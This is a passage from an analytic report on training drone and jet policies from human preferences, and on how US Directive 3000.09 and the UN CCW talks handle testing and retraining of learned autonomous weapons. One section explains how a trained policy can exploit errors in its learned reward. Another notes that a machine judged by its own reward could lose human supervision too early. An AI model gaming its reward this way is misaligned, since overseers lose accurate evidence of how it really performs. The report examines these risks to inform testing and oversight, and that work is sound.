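The full method reached 88.4 percent of the shaped reward's performance, compared with 55.2 percent for standard preference learning. This is promising, but there were only three runs and the scores varied widely. The gap between the two preference methods is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The bonus lowered the average score until the researchers added the restarts. They credit the formula and the bonus with the largest individual gains, but their simpler test with a walking figure supports this better than the drone results do.

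The simulated judge applied the shaped reward, so this test measured how well each method could recover a known formula, not whether people would like the resulting flights. To test that, the team had a human annotator, who reviewed 1,064 pairs and skipped 64 that were too hard to judge. Judging and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

The annotator had also written the shaped reward formula. Excluding ties, the annotator and the formula picked the same clip in 561 of 924 pairs (60.7 percent). The researchers argue that the disagreement must come from the formula, because the annotator knew exactly what the task was. This is partly convincing, but they did not report how often the annotator would repeat a choice if shown the same pair again. The program also selected some pairs because they were hard to predict, so the formula might agree with the annotator more often on ordinary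 pairs.

The team then flew the policies on a real 220-gram drone without further training. Policies trained with the shaped reward, standard preference learning, and the new method with simulated and human choices all completed continuous loops. The flights show that a policy trained on preferences can transfer from simulation to a real drone, but not that the new method is better than the standard one, since both succeeded.

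The best evidence that the method is useful is a second manoeuvre, a vertical figure of eight. The drone learned it from human choices alone, without a hand-written reward or any change to the training settings. Engineers had to translate the pilots' advice into a reward in AlphaDogfight, but here the reward was learned directly from people's choices.

### A readable reward, but no human judges

A neural network that scores flights is as hard to inspect as the policy it trains. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, instead used a reward tree to score the flights of a simulated fast jet. The tree applies a series of tests to each moment of a flight, such as whether the altitude is below 50, and each path through the tests ends in a "leaf" with a fixed score. The defence company Thales helped to fund the study.

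The program first uses the pairwise choices to estimate a score for each complete flight. It gives each leaf the average score of the flights that passed through it, weighted by the time each spent there. It then adds the questions that most reduce the number of wrongly predicted choices and removes those that contribute little. The finished trees had about 20 leaves.

The researchers trained policies on three tasks, using 1,000 choices between 200 flights. They compared each policy with one trained on the true reward, and measured the loss in performance as a share of the gap between the true-reward policy and random flying.

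| Task | Loss with a neural network | Loss with a reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Turn and follow a jet on a straight course | 0% | 12% |
| Chase a jet that manoeuvres erratically | −3% | 4% |
| Approach a runway to land | 1.4% | 5% |

These figures are medians of ten runs. The negative figure means that the policy trained on the learned reward did slightly better than the one trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave more useful guidance along the way. The tree reduced performance slightly in every task.

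In return, the researchers could find faults in a tree by reading it. The tree for the chase had learned to penalise low altitude, but not that the ideal distance from the other jet was 20, because its lowest distance threshold was 43.3. One leaf gave a high score when the other jet was far away, which the researchers traced to a single moment in one otherwise good flight.

They could also trace the altitude penalty back to 49 choices, and in each one the judge had preferred the flight that stayed above the limit. An investigator could trace a rule in a fielded system the same way, first to the choices behind it and then to the people who made them.

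Simulated judges made all of these choices, using formulas that the researchers had spent several hours writing. This makes the study weaker evidence about pilots. It shows that a tree can recover a hidden formula under favourable conditions. The formulas used only measurements from the list of 30 available to the tree, whereas a real pilot might value something not on the list, which no choice of questions could represent.

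Bewley and colleagues also tested imperfect judges. Performance held up well until about 20 percent of the choices were wrong, but these errors were random, so they tended to cancel out over many choices. If every pilot had the same bad habit, more choices would reinforce it. The team tested one systematic bias, in which the judge gave more weight to the end of a flight, and left studies with real experts for later.

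Other research suggests that scripted judges are a fair but uneven substitute for human ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares them on seven sets of simulated robot movements. The average score was 78.6 with scripted judges and 75.5 with people. But on one walking task, the scores were 108.1 and 90.8, so a developer who had tested only with scripted judges would have overestimated the result with people.

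### Feedback while the machine learns

People can also give feedback while a trial is under way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) applies the term to any reinforcement learning that relies on human feedback instead of an engineered reward, so the term covers live ratings as well as comparisons.

In the Cycle-of-Learning, a proposal led by the US Army Research Laboratory, a person first demonstrates the task, then intervenes when the machine is about to fail, and later only critiques what it does. The software builds a reward function from all three stages, and the machine then uses it to practise alone.

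Besides supplying an example of the right action, an intervention reveals a preference, because the person rejected the machine's action in that exact situation.

Deciding when to move to the next stage is the hard part. Waytowich and colleagues suggest switching when the machine reaches a set performance, when the available human data run out, or when its actions have a higher expected reward than the person's. The last rule is risky because the expected reward comes from the learned reward that the machine is trained to maximise. If that reward is wrong, the machine could appear to outperform the person and lose supervision too early.

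The proposal includes a plan to test the idea on a small drone but reports no experiment. The landing study by Goecks and colleagues covered demonstration and intervention. The best evidence for live critique comes from GUIDE, a system that researchers at Duke University and the Army laboratory tested on computer games.

For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 adults with no training in the tasks. Each watched a program learn to bowl, find treasure in a maze and catch an opponent at hide-and-seek. They rated its behaviour continuously by moving a mouse up and down a scale, for up to ten minutes per game. The system added these ratings to the game's own reward. It also shifted each rating back one or two seconds to match it with the action the person was probably reacting to.

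A second neural network learned to imitate the person's ratings and took over rating when the person stopped. The method raised the success rate by up to 30 percent over the same algorithm without human feedback, and matched that algorithm's performance in half the time. Bowling improved only slightly. Earlier studies of live feedback had mostly used fewer than ten people, often including the designers, so a gain with 50 untrained people is much stronger evidence.

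The 15 participants who did best in tests of skills such as reaction time and mental rotation generally trained better programs. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reexamined the recorded ratings to see whether they could make the results depend less on who gave the feedback. They confirmed that people's standards drift during training, since people often rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times.

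The researchers solved this by turning the ratings into preferences. The program compares only ratings given within the same five seconds, because the person's standard probably doesn't change much in that time. Ten ratings in that period produce 45 pairs, and the program treats a pair as a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5 percent of the full range. In another version, the program trains a reward model for each participant and uses a vote of all 50 models on every pair.

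With the 15 strongest participants, the individual version beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50 participants, it did slightly worse than GUIDE at finding treasure. Voting gave the best results overall. It also beat expert-written rewards in the treasure and hide-and-seek games, the only two that had such rewards for comparison.

In these games, unlike in the drone study, the researchers could check the judges' opinions against an independent measure of success: whether the program found the treasure or caught its opponent. But maze games are very different from flight, and *Pref-GUIDE* reused the earlier recordings without recruiting anyone new.

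### How human judges go wrong

The result of tuning by human preference can depend heavily on who is judging, even when none of the judges is mistaken. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) had three members of their laboratory tune the backflip of a real quadrotor. All three started with the same settings and judged 15 trials. One ended up with a small flip, another with a round one and the third with a fast one. The experiment adjusted only two timing values and did not train a neural network.

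Voting works well when there is a right answer. If nine judges each err independently 20 percent of the time, their majority is wrong only about 2 percent of the time. Voting is less suitable when the judges want different things. A majority might prefer a fast approach to a discreet one, but for a military drone that decision belongs to a commander, who can be held accountable for it. Bewley and colleagues propose learning a separate readable reward for each expert, which would at least show where the experts disagree.

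Fatigue is harder to correct. Ji and Chen list tiredness and lapses of attention among the sources of error in live ratings, and the Zurich annotator made 1,000 choices in under five hours. Comparing ratings over a few seconds helps when a judge's standard drifts slowly, but not when the judge has stopped paying attention. Developers could repeat some earlier pairs during a session and stop when the judge's answers become inconsistent.

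*AeroDPO* avoids the problem by using no human raters. Its program rewinds the simulator and automatically generates pairs of better and worse flights. This takes little effort and avoids rater fatigue, but the preferences reflect whatever standard the designers programmed. The method works for avoiding obstacles, where the standard is clear, but much less well for qualities that nobody can define.

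The judge also sees very little of the training. The Zurich annotator's 1,064 pairs amount to about 44 minutes of video, less than half a percent of the policy's roughly 167 hours of training flight (30 million steps at 50 steps per second). The judge would probably never see a fault that appears once in several hours.

Clips of 1.25 seconds can also end before the consequences of an action appear. A patrol drone holding steady close behind a lorry looks skilful in such a clip, but the driver may notice it a minute later. Longer clips would show this, but the judge would get through fewer of them, and it would be harder to work out which moment the judge disliked.

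Some qualities of a flight don't show in a video clip of any length. Annotators can see a drone's path but not how much energy it uses or how quickly it is rotating, and their impression depends on the camera angle, as Merk and colleagues acknowledge. People watching a screen would not have felt the negative g that made the X-62A's crew sick. Additional views and a display of forces and control commands would help if the annotators know how to read them.

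Comparisons also don't show whether the better flight is good enough. Adding 10 points to every clip's score leaves all the Bradley–Terry predictions unchanged, so the predictions can be the same for two excellent flights as for two terrible ones. Menn and colleagues address this by letting the judge report a crash, which can mean a real crash or behaviour the judge finds unacceptable. The program then ranks that trial below every successful one.

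In tests on mathematical functions, crash reports reduced failures by up to 63 percent. On a real pendulum that had to swing itself upright, failures fell from 8 to 4 in 20 trials. The method does not guarantee safety, because the program learns what leads to a crash only after one has happened.

### When a policy exploits the learned reward

Even careful judges leave errors in the reward model, and reinforcement learning tends to find them.

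Suppose 100 manoeuvres are equally good, and the reward model's scores for them contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score is too high by about 2.5 points on average. If the policy can try 10,000 such manoeuvres, this average error rises to about 3.9 points. A longer search therefore makes the problem worse, even though the reward model has not changed.

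The policy could have exploited the faulty leaf in the chase task to earn a high score by staying far from the jet it was supposed to chase. There is no sign that it did so, and it performed well overall, but a longer search might have found this exploit.

One protection against a policy that exploits errors in the reward model is to keep collecting human judgements during training. If the policy starts to exploit an error, the judge sees the new behaviour in the next clips and rejects it, and the reward model learns to score it lower. This works only while someone is still judging. In *Pref-GUIDE*, training on the two maze games continued for 50 minutes after the human feedback ended, so nobody could reject any trick the program discovered in that time. The independent game scores would have revealed a serious problem, but a task defined only by preferences has no independent score to check.

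Uncertainty estimates can help by lowering the reward where the five models disagree. Disagreement can reveal a shortage of choices to learn from, but not a bias that runs through all the choices, because all five models learn from the same ones. If a judge consistently favours flashy flying, the models will all reward it, and the uncertainty will be low even though the reward is wrong.

An expert can spot such a bias in a readable reward. If they find a rule that rewards high rotation rates, they can ask why it is there. But someone has to inspect the rules, and a tree with hundreds of leaves would be hardly more readable than a neural network.

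### The closest uses outside the laboratory

The published evidence on preference learning comes from research and civil aviation. No use in a fielded weapon is publicly documented, but developers disclose little about how they train such systems, so secret use is possible.

Some of that research is close to military use. The Army Research Laboratory helped fund and develop GUIDE. *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm* (2025) applies human feedback to groups of uncrewed boats. In a questionnaire, Mezzacappa and colleagues asked 22 soldiers how confident an AI system would have to be before they acted on its report of a person, a robot or a vehicle. The answers were meant to inform the designers of lethal autonomous weapons, but no policy learned from them.

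The nearest operational parallel is ACAS X, which warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers had to balance safety against unnecessary alerts, because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often. During its development, Lepird (2015), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, used pairwise choices by aviation experts from around the world to set that balance. Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, also cite ACAS X as a use of preference learning and apply a similar method to model how future air taxis might land.

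The ACAS X experts compared complete designs by their performance in simulation, rather than judging short clips. Testing one design took about 20 minutes on 512 high-performance computers. Comparing complete designs let the experts weigh near-collisions, which are far too rare to show up in a few minutes of video. Developers of a military drone could likewise ask experts to compare policies by how often each one loses its target or follows the wrong vehicle.

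## The United States directive on autonomous weapons: testing systems that learn

Even when experts have judged one policy better than another, someone still has to decide whether it is good enough for a weapon. In the United States, the rules for that decision are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. President Trump ordered another update in June 2026, but the department does not appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 text still applies.

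The directive has a few rules for "AI capabilities" but never mentions machine learning. Its other rules apply to learned software as they do to any other software in a weapon.

### Which weapons need senior review

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber tools, mines and all unarmed platforms. The unarmed patrol drone that follows a lorry is therefore outside its scope, no matter how the drone learned to fly.

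If an army fitted that drone with a missile, its category would depend on what the operator selects:

- If the operator picks one particular lorry, the drone is semi-autonomous.
- If the operator picks a particular convoy of five lorries, it is still semi-autonomous, because the definition allows a specific group of targets.
- If the operator sends it to attack any lorry of a certain model in a valley, it is autonomous, because a type of vehicle is not a specific group.

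An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. Most of these defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles, attack only objects and let an operator step in. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the review, but they must still be tested. So the three officials don't have to review a learned model that finds and ranks targets for an operator, even though it can strongly influence what the operator attacks.

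Before development, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that adequate test plans exist. Before fielding, they check the tests and whether someone will watch for changes in the environment, the data inputs and the way people use the weapon. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

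It is hard to tell how strict the review is in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 congressional report saying that no weapon was known to have gone through it. Breaking Defense reported a Pentagon statement that no system had been required to undergo the review, which could mean either that no programme had met the criteria or that those that did had received waivers. In January 2023 a defence official told campaign groups that he could not comment on individual weapons.

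### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the phrase, and people often take it to mean that a person must approve every shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an Army colonel who read it that way in 2021, and calls him "simply wrong". The 2023 version kept the phrase and sets out how to approve autonomous weapons, which would make little sense if a person had to approve every shot.

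The directive does not ban any type of weapon, as Lawfare points out. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon had believed autonomous weapons were banned.

A commander can exercise judgment before launch by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. The weapon must finish its attack within limits that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request more input. With a learned model, the commander's judgment depends on knowing the model's weaknesses. A commander who doesn't know that a drone's detector was trained only on summer footage lacks the most relevant fact when deciding whether to send it into a snowy valley. The directive requires training on a system's limitations, so test results have to reach the people who plan missions as well as the officials who approve weapons.

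A Senate committee has proposed a more detailed standard. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill from June 2026 that would require weapons to allow human supervision, intervention and a return to manual control. The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

Human supervision could be difficult to maintain when a drone loses its radio link. Recording the system's logic would help investigators, but a neural network has no readable logic to record. A drone could store the camera image, the confidence score and the model version, which would at least let engineers run the same decision again.

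### What a tester can ask about the training

The directive requires realistic tests against adaptive opponents who use countermeasures, and an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". It also requires testers to confirm that any AI is robust "according to design requirements". It does not set a number of trials or a maximum failure rate. It is meant to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and it has the under secretary for research oversee work on minimum thresholds.

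NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* criticises the directive for not covering specific testing protocols for AI. The criticism is fair, because two testers could follow the directive faithfully and still run very different tests, depending largely on what they ask about the system's training.

When a system is trained on a labelled dataset, testers can ask which places, seasons and sensors the images cover, and how many images contain no target. They can have new labellers mark a random sample without seeing the original labels, then count the disagreements. To test countermeasures, they need decoys and camouflage that the developer has never seen, because the developer could otherwise add them to the training data.

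If a system was trained with a simulator and a reward function, testers can ask for the full reward formula and the reason for each term. They can then write their own measure of mission success and search for simulated missions in which the policy earned a high reward but failed by that measure. Such a search would probably have revealed that Lockheed Martin's agent tended to let a nearly beaten opponent escape. Testers can also ask the engineers to predict the result of a real flight beforehand, which is harder than adjusting a simulator to match the flight afterwards.

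When a system was trained with human feedback, testers can ask who the judges were, what instructions and camera views they had, and how often they made the same choice when shown the same pair of examples again. A different group should judge the finished policy, since the original judges would probably approve of behavior that reflects their own preferences. Testers should also compare those preferences with the rules for using the weapon. If the judges preferred fast, decisive approaches, for example, the policy may leave an operator too little time to intervene.

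Answering these questions requires access to the developer's records. The directive provides some basis for this access by requiring auditable data sources and design procedures, but a company could still argue that its reward function or its judges' answers are trade secrets. The contract would need to settle this before training starts.

### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose a weapon's recognition system passes 300 independent trials without a failure. The 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate *p*, the same measure as for the X-62A's flights, is the value at which the chance of passing *n* trials in a row falls to 5 percent:

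(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The limit for 300 trials without a failure is therefore about 1 percent. Those trials support the claim that the system fails less than once in 100 uses. Supporting a claim of less than once in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the system fails once during testing, the 1 percent claim takes about 470 trials instead of 300.

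A good system can easily miss this standard. If its true failure rate is 0.5 percent, well below the limit, it has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure (0.995³⁰⁰). Developers who keep repeating the test will eventually get a clean run, so testers need to count every attempt.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. If 270 of the 300 trials took place over sand and 30 over rock, the limit for rock alone is 9.5 percent. If the team instead ran 30 trials at each of ten sites, and success depended entirely on the site, the 300 trials would be equivalent to only about ten independent ones, and the limit would be 26 percent.

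The White House memorandum that ordered the directive's update makes a related distinction between reliability, which it defines as performance "under given conditions", and robustness, which it defines as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. Trials without failures in one place support a claim of reliability, but to support a claim of robustness, testers have to change the conditions until the system starts to fail.

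As with the X-62A's agents, the limit strictly applies only to the version that the team tested.

### When retraining counts as a change

The directive has separate rules for testing a changed weapon again and for sending it back to senior officials.

After a weapon's initial operational testing, any change must undergo "appropriate" testing to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, can also order tests of each new or revised "operating state", a variable that describes the system's status. If a change affects how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need new operational tests.

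This suits conventional software better than learned software. An armed drone might have three states: searching, tracking and attacking. If engineers add a fourth, the drone obviously needs new tests. If they retrain the detector, the drone keeps the same three states and may move between them under the same written rules, but it could start tracking tractors. The general rule still requires some testing, but the more specific triggers might not apply.

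A changed weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive does not specify whether retraining counts as changing an algorithm. Retraining can keep a network's structure and training method the same while changing the numerical values that determine what the weapon recognises. If the weapon's behaviour has changed noticeably, the argument that its algorithm is the same is weak.

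A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only when a service or agency asks. The organisation that wants to field an update is therefore the first to judge whether it is substantial. Human Rights Watch had already asked for more clarity about who decides when a review is necessary.

The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the AI with new data. Before fielding, officials must verify that reprogramming is quick enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible because a dangerous fault is worse the longer it takes to fix, but rapid reprogramming can also introduce new faults within days.

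### Project AMMO: new models for undersea drones

The US Navy already retrains models after deploying them. Its Project AMMO supplies recognition software to uncrewed underwater vehicles that search for mines. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, hired five companies in autumn 2022 to build the tools for modifying, tracking and redeploying the models, according to ExecutiveBiz.

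The vehicles scan the seabed with sonar, and the models help distinguish mines from harmless objects such as fish traps. Sailors used to do most of this sorting and still review the images. Officials told Bloomberg in 2024 that missions had become two days shorter and needed ten fewer sailors.

Models need retraining for different seabeds because an object on sand looks different from the same object on rock or among debris. A Navy SBIR request for research, *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, adds that marine life in coastal waters creates clutter that is hard for existing software to distinguish from targets. Another Navy SBIR request, *Robust Maritime Target Recognition*, says that systems for recognising ships tend to perform impressively only in the exact conditions of their training.

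Operators of the Lionfish underwater vehicle used to have to remove its software and post it to engineers, who returned it six months later, according to the unit's director, Doug Beck, in *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles* (Taylor, 2024). With AMMO, the Navy can send a new model to a vehicle by remote link when the vehicle surfaces. Domino Data Lab, one of the five companies, says the project's tools handle deployment, monitoring and governance, which leaves the Navy's developers free to create and refine models.

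Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project, told Bloomberg that deployment time had fallen from six months to less than a week. Domino Data Lab puts it at six days and claims that retraining time has fallen from 12 months to six days. If the two steps follow each other, a complete update takes about 12 days. None of these figures shows how much of that time the Navy spends on testing.

The public accounts do not name the official who approves a new model or give the score it must reach. Domino says the process meets strict accreditation requirements, so some formal approval exists. However, accreditation of defence software often concerns cybersecurity more than accuracy. The White House memorandum requires that no company be able to materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, so a supplier should not be able to send out a retrained model on its own.

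Directive 3000.09 probably does not apply to AMMO, because the vehicles are unarmed. Human review makes fast updates safer. If a new model mistakes fish traps for mines, sailors lose time. A missed mine is more serious, and a reviewer can catch it only if the system shows them the image.

The Navy wants to use the technology more widely. In 2024 it was exploring whether the models could identify enemy ships and planes. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports that a new award extended the project beyond mines. Tom's Hardware reports that in 2026 the Navy signed a deal worth up to $100 million to update mine-detection models within days, an urgent need in the Strait of Hormuz. If the Navy ever puts such a model in a weapon that chooses its own targets, it will need to decide who approves each version.

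### Fast updates or full retesting

The best argument for fast updates is that old test results also lose their value when the enemy changes. If an opponent lays a new type of mine, keeping a model that passed every test last year means relying on software that nobody has tested against that mine.

There are also good reasons for full retesting. Retraining on rocky seabeds can make a model worse on sandy ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The enemy could also place decoys in the waters where the new data are collected, to mislead the next version. But with an update every six days, 300 trials per version would mean 50 trials a day, which is hardly possible with real vehicles at sea.

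Suppose the current model misses 30 percent of a new type of mine. A retrained model should miss only 5 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that a training fault makes it miss 60 percent. On average it would miss 10.5 percent (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60), so sending it out immediately is better than waiting months. But testing it on even 20 recordings of the new mine would almost certainly reveal a 60 percent miss rate and might take an hour, so skipping all testing would be hard to justify.

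The balance of risks is different for a weapon. A drone with an outdated model may fail to find a target and return without firing, but one with a faulty new model may mistake a bus for a target and kill the people inside. It makes sense to accept a quick update for a mine detector and demand far more evidence for an armed drone, even if both use the same kind of network.

One compromise is to test every new version on a large library of recordings that the developer never uses for training. This works well for recognition, because a model's answer does not change the recording. It works less well for a policy that steers, because each action changes what the vehicle sees next, so testers have to rely on a simulator. The new version can also run alongside the old one on real missions, where the software records the new version's answers but does not act on them.

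Officials could also approve a range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices with AI: a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. For an armed drone with approval for certain vehicles in certain terrain, such a plan might look like this:

| Change to the drone | Evidence before use | New senior review? |
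|---|---|---|
| More images of the same vehicles and terrain | All earlier recorded tests, then a period of close supervision | Probably not |
| First use in snow | Trials in snow, including with decoys | Yes, if the approval did not include snow |
| A new type of target | Trials with that target and with civilian vehicles that resemble it | Probably |
| A new reward function for the attack policy | New simulator tests and live trials of the whole system | Probably |

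The plan would need a way to return quickly to the previous version. It would also need a limit on total change, because 20 small updates could add up to a very different weapon. Testers could compare each new version with both the previous version and the last one officials approved. A safety filter that stays the same through every update would add some protection.

### Faster fielding and a smaller testing office

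The Pentagon's leaders have mostly favoured speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for the department to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board could in principle waive its rules, although federal law separately requires operational testing of major weapon programmes.

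In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the independent testing office cut to 46 staff, about half the previous number. The Arms Control Association reports that the 2027 budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds. Under the directive, this office oversees standards for testing changes to a fielded weapon and can order new tests. With fewer people and more frequent updates, it will have to leave more of those decisions to the services that want the weapons.

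In October 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. Officials told the office that weapons and other projects that use AI did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. The projects it surveyed included systems for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage.

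The June memorandum gave the department 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for clarifying the existing definitions instead of replacing them. Clearer definitions would help determine which weapons need review, but for systems that learn, a definition of "substantially differ" that covers retraining would matter more. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days. These methods could fill the gap NOTUS identified, though some may be classified.

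In July 2026 the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* gave one manager authority over developing, buying and fielding most uncrewed systems, including underwater ones. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it on 2 December (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single manager could make it much clearer who approves an update, but a manager whose main task is to field weapons quickly should not be the only judge of whether they have been tested enough.

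The Senate committee's draft would write the review process into law, so a board that can waive only non-statutory rules could not waive it. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Testers could use those records to add cases to their trials and to check whether a fault that a programme corrected has returned in a later version.

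## The United Nations talks: responsibility for behaviour that was learned

The American directive binds only American forces. Since 2014, states have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

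In 2023 the CCW's members gave a group of government experts three years to formulate elements of an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without settling whether it would be binding. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. On 21 November the CCW's Review Conference agreed to continue the work but did not open treaty negotiations.

### What the draft asked of learned systems

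The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, shows what states were considering before the final cuts. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, and several of its provisions affect training.

| Subject | Provision in the December draft | Effect on learned software |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Prevent and mitigate unintended bias "as much as possible", including in data sets | Covers labelled footage, but does not name reward functions or human ratings |
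| Testing | Test and evaluate, with realistic simulations of operational use | Sets no pass mark |
| Prediction | Do not use a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires | Rules out a policy whose users cannot foresee its effects |
| Learning in use | Do not let the weapon significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by real-time learning | Does not cover retraining between missions |
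| Modification | Review changes with a significant impact on how the weapon finds, selects and engages targets | Covers retraining if the impact is significant |
| Human control | Ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Leaves the amount of control to the circumstances |

The clause on real-time learning would affect few of the systems described so far. The X-62A's agents and the Navy's mine detectors change when engineers retrain them between missions, so the clause on modification matters more.

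The bias clause no longer named AI models, a change Acheson (2026) discusses in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. The omission is a weakness, because a model can also acquire a bias from its reward function or from the people who rate its behaviour. The word "including" allows the clause to cover those sources, but a government that checked only its images could claim to have followed the text.

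According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later said that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Choosing a particular enemy formation counts as choosing a specific group of targets, but choosing a class of vehicle does not, because the system then decides which vehicles to attack. The American directive makes a similar distinction.

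### The argument over predictability

In the last week of talks, delegations argued over whether weapons should have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records Ukraine saying that requiring predictability and reliability was "ordinary common sense". Ukraine also wanted to require armies to mitigate bias, as one of the precautions they must take in an attack. Australia and Singapore preferred a qualifier such as "adequately" predictable, and Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking what standard applied.

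If a drone picks the right vehicle in 99 of 100 trials, its users can predict how often it will fail but not which vehicle it will get wrong. A legal standard would have to specify which kind of prediction it requires.

Britain explained that engineers use "traceable" to mean that someone can reconstruct a system's life cycle, the history of its data and the logic of its decisions. It suggested keeping only "explainability", because the two ideas are closely related. With learned software, however, a developer might be able to trace every image used to train a detector and still be unable to explain why it mistook a tractor for a gun.

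Mexico and Ukraine wanted testing to include realistic simulations, while Britain wanted to require simulations only "when necessary". Mexico also accepted a proposal from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) to mention representativeness. This may have been the most useful suggestion for learned systems, because a simulation can look realistic and still leave out the snow, decoys or civilian traffic that the weapon will encounter.

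The group deleted much of this wording on the final day. American and Russian diplomats pushed through the deletions in a closed meeting, with about ten lawyers on each side, according to Xinhua's summary (2026) of a Washington Post report. The group dropped the requirements for predictable and reliable operation and for considering ethics, as well as human review of AI-selected targets before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also highlights the loss of human review. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists explainability, traceability, and references to design and development as further deletions.

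The Post noted that the American directive contains provisions similar to several of the deleted ones. The United States may therefore object less to the practices than to committing to them internationally, although it is also rewriting the directive.

The wording on human control changed too. Human Rights Watch had urged the group to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control", but the new phrase was "control and human judgment". Greece accepted it because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey put on record that the phrase does not require constant, direct control.

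In den Bosch called the result "monumental" when he presented it a week later, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the adopted elements still cover human judgment, responsibility and measures to reduce risk, and require that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. The bias measures probably survived in some form. Armenia had welcomed them in the draft that delegates discussed a day before adoption, and accounts of the deletions do not mention them.

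### The November decision

By September 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria, one of the strongest supporters of a treaty, told the preparatory meeting that the report fell well below its expectations but that another round of discussions without a mandate to negotiate would resolve nothing.

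The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wanted a treaty. It called on states to strengthen the text and use the Review Conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol (ICRC, 2026). Since 2021 it has recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limiting all others. In August it and the United Nations renewed their joint appeal for bans and restrictions (Keaten, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

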